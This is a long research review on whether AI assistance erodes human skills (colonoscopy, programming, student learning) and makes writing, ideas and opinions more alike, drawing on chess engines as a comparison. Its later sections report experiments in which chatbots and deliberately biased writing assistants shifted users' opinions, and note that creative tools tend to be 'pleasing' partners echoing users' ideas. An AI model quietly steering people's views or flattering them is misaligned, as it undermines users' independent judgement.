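The results probably differ in part because of what the AI replaced. The Turkish students could have it solve maths problems, which was the skill their exam tested. In the American trial, AI did some of the drafting. Students spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, and they were tested on what they had read. The Berlin students had no exercises to hand over.

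Students in both IZA trials also knew that a test was coming and that they would earn more for doing well. Liu and colleagues removed the AI without warning and paid a flat fee. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui also used a surprise test, 45 days after Brazilian undergraduates had studied a topic with or without ChatGPT. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% of the answers right, and the others got 68.5%. The trial began with 120 students, but the reported statistics imply the comparison included only 85, so the result may partly depend on which students came back for the test.

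This pattern fits the idea that people use AI more productively when they expect to be tested without it. But the trials also differed in subject, length and type of AI, so they are far from proving it. The Turkish students are a likely exception, because they learned less even though schoolchildren generally expect exams. Researchers could settle the question by giving everyone the same AI and telling only half of them that they will be tested without it.

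People don't reliably notice whether they have learned. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes an experiment with a board game in which players try to finish with the most discs on 64 squares. Players with AI advice finished with 27 discs on average, and players without it finished with 22. When everyone then played alone, the players who had received advice had no reliable advantage but still rated their own success higher. Players could see the score on the board, so clear results may not be enough to correct how people judge their own performance.

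### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Some of these losses might not matter. Few people regret being slower at long division than a clerk was a century ago, because a calculator is always available and doesn't make mistakes. Yao accepts that routine loss of skill looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable, but not where the tool is weak or absent.

The harm from lost skill depends on how often the software is unavailable. Suppose a clinic performs 1,000 colonoscopies a year, and using the software has lowered its doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate by 6 percentage points, as the Polish figures suggest. Suppose also that the software fully makes up for this loss when it is on. If it fails in 1% of examinations, the clinic misses adenomas in 0.6 extra patients a year. If it is off half the time, the clinic misses them in 30 extra patients. Retraining the doctors might not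 be worthwhile in the first case, but it clearly would be in the second.

Losing a skill is harmless only if the machine is reliable enough that people no longer need the skill to check it. Programming doesn't meet this condition where people still review AI-written code, because reviewers have to find errors, and the programmers with AI did worst at that. Shen and Tamkin expect an even greater loss of knowledge with assistants that write code without waiting for questions, because their users don't have to think about what to ask.

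A skill can also be needed to learn another. An accountant can safely leave fractions to a computer, but Liu and colleagues point out that a child who never masters them will struggle with algebra. The Texas Lawbook similarly accepts calculators for simple sums, but objects to a future in which people edit AI's legal writing without ever having learned to write it. That objection is stronger if lawyers learn to judge arguments by writing than if writing mainly records thoughts they have already worked out.

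A choice that makes sense for one firm may also harm its profession. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's productivity gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI, while firms hire fewer of the juniors who would replace them. A firm could benefit for years before a shortage of experts appeared. The patent-lawyer trial gives this worry some support, since only the senior lawyers clearly learned from the tool.

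People can reasonably let a skill go when a machine is always available for the task, nobody needs the skill to check the machine's work, and nothing else people need to learn depends on it. This reasoning doesn't apply to chess, because players want to play well themselves, however good the engine is.

### Exams and practice without AI

Schools can copy the ban on engines by holding exams in person and without technology. No More Marking argues that such exams would also improve how students use AI beforehand, by giving them a reason to learn from it. It acknowledges the main objection, that school should prepare people for life, where technology is allowed. The objection is weaker for skills people need to check AI or to learn something harder.

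Competitive programming is the closest comparison to chess. Yao studied 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests where nothing prevents people from using AI. Some of them also competed in two major contests that forbid AI and supervise their finals in person. Yao could not see who used AI, and instead looked for signs of it, such as users solving more problems on the first attempt and retrying less.

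Ordinary users with stronger traces of AI improved less. A one-standard-deviation difference was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. There was no clear link among users who took part in the supervised contests. In the university contest, recent entrants whose practice had shifted further towards the AI pattern tended to score higher, though this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

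The ban may have encouraged these contestants to use AI for learning. Yao prefers the explanation that the qualifying rounds let in people who had used AI to learn and kept out those who had used it as a substitute. In that case, the ban would select skilled contestants without making them more skilled. A third possibility is that the traces partly measure ability, because good programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt.

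Unless a ban on AI is enforced, some people will ignore it. In an early version of the programming experiment, 35% of the participants barred from using AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by changing platforms and recording participants' screens.

The workplace equivalent of the ban would be regular practice without AI. Pilots are a common comparison. Fortune (2025) notes earlier evidence that people in aviation rely too much on automation, but that doesn't show that scheduled practice solves the problem.

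The Polish centres already had something like scheduled practice. After the software arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, but their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, working without it every few days was not enough to prevent it. But the days without it were part of a trial of the software, not training, and the doctors could not quickly learn what they had missed, whereas a chess player who loses a game can find the mistake that evening.

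Feedback might make such practice more useful. *Designing Against Deskilling* tested feedback that made people more aware of how they were using an AI assistant. People who received it relied on the assistant for fewer answers, and on a later test without AI they scored about as well as people who had never had the assistant. A hospital could try something similar by having a second doctor review recordings from the days without AI and report any missed growths. It could test whether these reports work by introducing them for a randomly chosen half of its doctors.

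## Does AI advice make writing, ideas and preferences more alike?

People who take ideas from AI tend to produce work that others rate more highly but that is more like one another's, at least in short writing and brainstorming tasks. The added similarity shrinks or disappears when people think of the idea themselves and use AI only to polish it, or when they are deliberately given different suggestions. There is much less evidence that AI advice changes what people want, although a conversation with a chatbot can shift opinions for a month or more.

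### The argument from chess

Someone who expects AI to make people more alike can borrow the example of chess engines and argue from four premises:

1. Many people consult a few AI models that resemble one another.
2. The models favour a narrow range of answers.
3. People adopt what the models offer.
4. Nothing pushes people apart again.

If all four premises hold, people's choices will converge. Chess meets the first three better than almost any other activity. Strong players study with a handful of engines, which usually agree on the best moves, and they memorize what the engines recommend. Yet masters' first moves are about as varied as they were before strong engines, and only some later choices show signs of narrowing. The fourth premise fails because opponents prepare for a predictable player.

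Chess also has wins and losses, which will eventually show whether an engine was wrong. If every player gives up a line because an engine has refuted it, the openings in use are less varied but the players are better informed. When thousands of students build their essays around the same metaphor, no comparable result shows whether the metaphors they passed over were better.

### How similar are the models' answers?

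In October 2026 the chess player and author Jennifer Shahade asked Claude and ChatGPT to pick a chess piece. Each chose the knight ten times in a row (Shahade 2026, *The Knight and the Seven of Hearts*). Both also pick certain playing cards and the number seven more often than others. But people also tend to pick seven when asked for a number from one to ten, so a fair test has to compare the models with people.

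Most researchers make this comparison with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists a and b is

a·b / (|a| |b|)

where a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists as arrows in space. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have nothing to do with each other. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance.

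Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from seven companies. One test asks for unusual uses of an object such as a fork. The average distance between two people's lists was 0.738, and between two models' lists it was 0.459. The models' lists were more alike even though their ideas, judged one at a time, were slightly more original than people's. Shared phrasing explains some of the gap, which was smaller when the researchers compared only one-word answers (0.850 for people and 0.708 for models).

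Switching to another company's model may not help much. In the same study, models from different companies were hardly more varied than five versions of Meta's Llama (0.445 against 0.441). *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests this is because the models learn from overlapping collections of web text, all train to predict the next word, and then go through similar fine-tuning. It draws these reasons from earlier research, and companies keep too much of their training secret for outsiders to test these explanations fully. Fine-tuning probably matters, since *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) found that models tuned to follow instructions gave less varied answers than the versions they came from.

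#### The time-is-a-river dispute

The best-known study of this sameness, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to advertise an iPhone case, models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

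The models do repeat themselves, but those figures exaggerate how much. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examines pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one metaphor that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, compared with the 61% of pairs that Jiang and colleagues found above that level, even with a setting intended to increase variety.

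Counts of ideas are easier to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, 85% used a river. If two people each ask once and get one of these answers at random, the chance that both get a river is 0.85², or about 72%. If only half of people adopt the suggestion they receive, the chance that both take a river from AI falls to (0.5 × 0.85)², or about 18%. How alike people become therefore depends heavily on how many adopt the suggestions they receive, which is the third premise.

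Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Comparing time to a river is one of the oldest metaphors, and nobody knows how many people would use it. The researchers began collecting answers from people online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

#### Arguments and style

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written essays from 195 debates in a New York Times opinion series with essays five models wrote on the same questions. In samples of up to five essays, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. When a debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended sensible hygiene without the anxiety, while the human contributors also wrote about religious purification, advertising and cultural differences.

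The comparison favours the human writers in two ways. The newspaper invited its contributors, and an editor planning a debate has good reason to choose people who disagree. Kim and colleagues also used only one representative argument per model, which leaves out any variety within a model's writing. When they told each model to make its essays as different as possible, between 45% and 82% of the arguments were unique, depending on the model. But a typical model still missed about half of the arguments people had made.

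Style may narrow more than content. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by models on the same topics. The average distance in content between essays in the same group was nearly the same for people (0.825) and models (0.824), but the distance in style was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. The essays covered several topics, so differences between topics may have hidden some similarities among essays on the same topic.

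### What happens when people use the ideas

Similar answers from models don't prove that their users will write similar things. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a finding that essays by people added roughly two to eight times as much to a collection's diversity as essays by GPT-4. But most such studies compare purely human text with purely AI text, according to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), and few people who use AI always submit its answers unedited.

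In the experiment that made the question prominent, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, others could request up to five, and 88% of those with access requested at least one. Other people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had help. Access to up to five ideas raised ratings by 8.1% for novelty and 9.0% for usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed. The least creative writers gained the most, while the most creative gained almost nothing.

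The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the others in its group rose by 0.9 points with one AI idea and by 0.7 with five. These increases are about a tenth of the range among unaided stories, where the least and most typical were 8.1 points apart.

Much larger effects appear when the task is more constrained. Youngblood and colleagues describe a study in which people invented a toy that used a brick and a fan. Nine people who worked with ChatGPT independently called theirs the "Build-a-Breeze Castle". *AI and jobs* (2025) reports that only 6% of the ideas developed with ChatGPT were unique, compared with all of the unaided ideas. That review presents the toy study as part of the same pattern as the Lichess study of chess openings, where the evidence of convergence is much weaker.

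In another experiment that Youngblood and colleagues cite, each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a non-AI tool, but different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT. Users could easily miss this, because someone who gets five different suggestions can't tell whether other people got the same five.

#### Ideas or polish

AI's effect on variety depends greatly on which part of the work people give it. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), 644 people wrote metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. One group had no AI. Another received five AI-suggested metaphors with explanations. People in the third group wrote their own metaphor, and AI then suggested ways to explain it. The table shows the average similarity between each metaphor and the others in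 its group, so lower numbers mean more variety.

| | Native English speakers | Other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggested only the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became clearly more alike when AI suggested them, but not when people wrote their own. Without AI, people whose first language was not English produced more varied metaphors than native speakers did. When AI suggested the ideas, that difference was too small to detect. When the researchers included the explanations in the comparison, responses were more alike both in the group given AI ideas and in the group given AI polishing than in the group without AI.

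Writers have little reason to choose the method that preserves variety. Raters found the metaphors more fitting and better explained when AI had supplied the ideas, for both native and non-native speakers. When AI helped only with the explanation, native speakers still gained, but non-native speakers got no clear benefit. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person does better by doing something that leaves the group worse off.

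#### Experiments without narrowing

In some experiments, AI ideas left variety intact or increased it. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues asked more than 800 volunteers for a creative use of an everyday object such as a tyre. Before answering, they saw examples from earlier participants, from ChatGPT or from both. When most examples came from ChatGPT, people's ideas were more varied, though no more creative, and the variety grew faster from one participant to the next.

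Much of the difference from the story experiment probably comes from the choice of comparison group. Doshi and Hauser compared people who saw AI ideas with people who saw nothing. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared people who saw AI ideas with people who saw one another's ideas, which also makes people more alike. AI can therefore make ideas more alike among people who would otherwise think alone, and more varied in a group that keeps repeating itself.

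Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, removed the narrowing by varying the suggestions. They built on the story experiment by inventing ten characters, each with its own background and way of thinking, and having a model write 30 plots as each one. Plots by different characters had an average similarity of 82.9 out of 100, compared with 91.0 for plots from one plain instruction. People who received the characters' plots wrote stories that were as varied as those written without AI help. The characters may not explain all of the added variety, because Wan and Kalman also used a newer model for these plots and had it write each character's plots in one batch, where it could avoid repeating itself.

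In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had people write essays with no AI, with one general assistant or with two assistants in different roles. Essays improved with AI, and ideas stayed more varied with two assistants than with one. The two assistants also ran on different models, so the greater variety could have come from either the roles or the models.

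Asking models for originality is less reliable. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, among other instructions. The share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. Wenger and Kenett told models to be bold and promised them $200 for the most creative answers. This raised the average distance between the models' answers from 0.459 to 0.576, while people's answers averaged 0.738 without such encouragement.

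### Where it pays to be different

None of these experiments rewarded people for differing from one another, so they could not show whether competition would undo the narrowing. Fields vary in how much they reward difference and in how soon people find out whether advice was good.

| Field | Does it pay to be different? | When does it become clear which advice was good? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes, because opponents prepare for familiar choices | Usually the same day |
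| Trading | Yes, once many others have made the same trade | Quickly, but luck can hide bad advice |
| Advertising | Often, because people ignore familiar ads | Within weeks, if the company tests its ads |
| Research | Yes, because the first to publish gets the credit | Often after years |
| Routine writing | Rarely | Often never |
| Personal advice | Hardly ever | After years, if at all |

Trading comes closest to chess. Suppose a share is worth $110 and costs $100. The first investor to get this tip from an AI model can gain $10 a share, but if thousands get it at the same moment, they bid the price up to $110 and most of them gain nothing. That gives them a reason to look for trades the model didn't suggest. The incentive to differ is weaker than in chess because a trade can stay profitable for months while more people join it. If the shared advice is wrong, everyone who followed it loses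 at once. Economists and computer scientists study this danger under the name "algorithmic monoculture", which means that many decision-makers rely on one system and make the same mistakes.

AI seems at first to make ads more alike. Wan and Kalman cite an experiment in which similarity between people's ads rose by 60% when AI drafted them and by 32% when AI only reviewed them. The ads were also more effective, which gives advertisers a reason to use AI at first. But once competitors' ads look the same, a company may lose customers' attention, which gives it a reason to move away from AI's suggestions.

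Scientists compete to be first, so two laboratories that ask the same model what to study next may race for the same result. This competition should make them vary their questions, but it gives them less reason to vary their methods. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) draws on earlier work to predict that researchers who rely on one model will analyse data in more similar ways. But its subtitle describes AI agents as "methodologically diverse", so the prediction may not hold for every kind of analysis.

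Routine writing has no such pressure, and may not need it. Wan and Kalman also cite a study in which people summarized scientific abstracts. Summaries written with AI help were much more alike, with a homogeneity score of 45.6% compared with 27.1% without it, but they also kept more of the original keywords. Accurate summaries of the same abstract ought to resemble each other, as should safety instructions or reminders about an unpaid bill.

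Automatic evaluators may even reward sameness in opinion writing. Kim and colleagues ran essays through six of them, most of which developers use to judge or train models. All six gave higher scores to essays with a common argument than to essays with a rare one, though for one evaluator the difference among human essays could have been due to chance. If developers train models on such scores, the next models will learn to make common arguments more often.

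Personal advice differs most from chess. If a model gives a million people the same suggestion about how to apologize to a friend, no opponent benefits from the repetition, and none of those people can replay the conversation with different advice. In this area, models' answers are also more similar to each other than to people's. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared views on how people in different cultures express feelings such as friendliness. The models' answers had an average correlation of 0.72 with each other and only 0.47 with people's.

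### Preference drift

Preference drift is a gradual change in what a person wants or values, here caused by taking AI advice. It is hard to recognize because other changes can lead to the same choice.

Suppose a chess player gives up the sharp Najdorf for the solid Petroff. The player may have learned from an engine that the Petroff is better than they thought, and so found a better way to get what they already wanted. Or the player may have changed strategy because the next opponent knows the Najdorf very well, and will switch back next week. Or a trainer may have persuaded the player that quiet games suit them. Persuasion can change beliefs or desires, but it is deliberate, and the persuader usually gives reasons that the player can examine and reject.

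With preference drift, the player follows the engine for years and slowly comes to like quiet positions, though no one has argued for them. The player would now choose a quiet position over a sharp one with the same chance of winning. To detect drift, researchers would have to offer that kind of choice, where neither the expected result nor the opponent gives a reason to prefer one option.

Carlsen took up AlphaZero's kind of long-term sacrifice and said that the program had made him "a very different player", but it is hard to tell why he changed. He may have learned that such sacrifices work better than people had believed, seen that opponents were not used to facing them, or come to enjoy them after admiring AlphaZero's games. His moves would be the same in all three cases. His long unbeaten run doesn't show which explanation is right either, because a player who had only acquired a taste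 for sound sacrifices could also keep winning.

Even if Carlsen's taste did change, his aim on the board did not. The rules of chess define success, so engines can change which positions players like but can hardly change what they are trying to achieve. A change of aims would show up elsewhere, such as in whether a player still wants to compete. Carlsen did stop defending his world title, but nothing connects that decision with AlphaZero.

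Most advice outside games has no fixed aim. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to accept a better-paid job in another city is partly asking how much money should matter compared with friends. After many such conversations, that person may weigh the two differently, and there are no game results by which to judge whether the change was learning or drift. Chess is therefore least informative about preference drift in the cases where it would matter most.

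### Do chatbots change people's opinions?

AI can shift opinions, at least in experiments. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jakesch and others, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, in which about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers set to favour one side. These people argued for that side more often and leaned towards it in a survey immediately afterwards. This is closer to drift than to ordinary persuasion, because the assistant only suggested how to continue sentences and never presented a case. But an opinion about the effects of social media is partly a belief about facts, so the study does not show that people's values changed.

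Kim and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Fisher and others in which Democrats and Republicans discussed political questions with chatbots. People moved towards the chatbot's political bias, even when it went against their own party.

Such shifts vary in how long they last. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with GPT-4 lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect showed no sign of fading two months later. In much larger experiments on British political issues, published by Hackenburg and others in 2025, roughly 40% of the initial shift remained after a month. In both cases the chatbot was openly trying to persuade. The survey after the social media task came too soon to show whether a writing assistant's subtler influence lasts.

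A shift in opinion does not always make people more alike. Suppose each person has an opinion x on a scale from 0 to 100, the assistant favours position m, and a conversation moves the person a fraction s of the way there. The new opinion is

x + s(m − x)

If two people start at 30 and 70, and an assistant's advice pulls both towards 50 with an s of 0.1, they end up at 32 and 68, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 36. If 40% of the shift lasts a month, the gap is then 38.4. If the advice is instead what each person wants to hear, and pulls the first towards 0 and the second towards 100, they end up at 27 and 73, and the gap grows to 46. The second case is realistic, since a survey that Youngblood and colleagues cite found that most tools for creative work are "pleasing" partners, which offer something similar to what the user has just proposed.

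#### Words

Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often have also become more common in human speech. A 2024 study by Yakura, one of the two researchers behind the metaphor experiment, and others examined academic talks on YouTube and, in a later version, conversational podcasts. After ChatGPT's release, speakers abruptly began to use words such as "delve" and "meticulous" more often. Some may have been reading out text that AI had edited, and Shahade describes influencers whose verbal habits suggest this. Other people could then pick up the words from them without using a chatbot.

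People can adopt a new word without changing their opinions, and vocabulary also changes without AI. Changes in cultural style may matter more. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites research in which AI suggestions moved culturally distinct writing towards the styles the model represents most strongly.

### When people and models learn from each other

Because models learn from what people write and people now learn from models, a small bias could grow as it passes back and forth. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment by Glickman and Sharot that tested one cycle of this process. People first made a series of either-or judgements and chose one answer 53% of the time, where 50% would have been unbiased. A network trained on those judgements chose it 65% of the time. New participants who interacted with the network started at 50% and reached 61% by the end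 of six rounds. When people learned from other people instead, the bias did not grow.

The network turned a bias of 3 percentage points into one of 15, and the new participants adopted 11 of those 15 points. The bias can't keep growing at that rate, because a second network that multiplied the participants' bias by five again would choose the favoured answer 105% of the time. One turn of the loop isn't enough to tell where the amplification would level off.

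People can keep an AI's bias after they stop using it. In a separate experiment that Youngblood and colleagues cite, people who had worked with a biased classifier later made the same mistakes without it. In principle, the same loop could reduce variety in writing, because models trained repeatedly on AI-written text tend to produce less of the rarer kinds. But developers can choose what a model trains on, and people keep adding their own writing.

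Experiments in which participants pass work along a chain suggest that these human additions matter. In one that Youngblood and colleagues describe, people and models rewrote each other's stories. Model-only groups began with the most varied stories, but after several rounds the mixed groups' stories were more varied. The models tended to discard the stories they received, while people kept characters and plots going.

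People can also keep passing on a good idea from a machine after the machine is gone. Brinkmann and others ran a problem-solving experiment over several generations, each a new batch of participants, and placed three AI agents in the first. The agents used a counterintuitive strategy that only about one person in 600 found alone. It spread to the human participants and survived through four further generations made up only of people.
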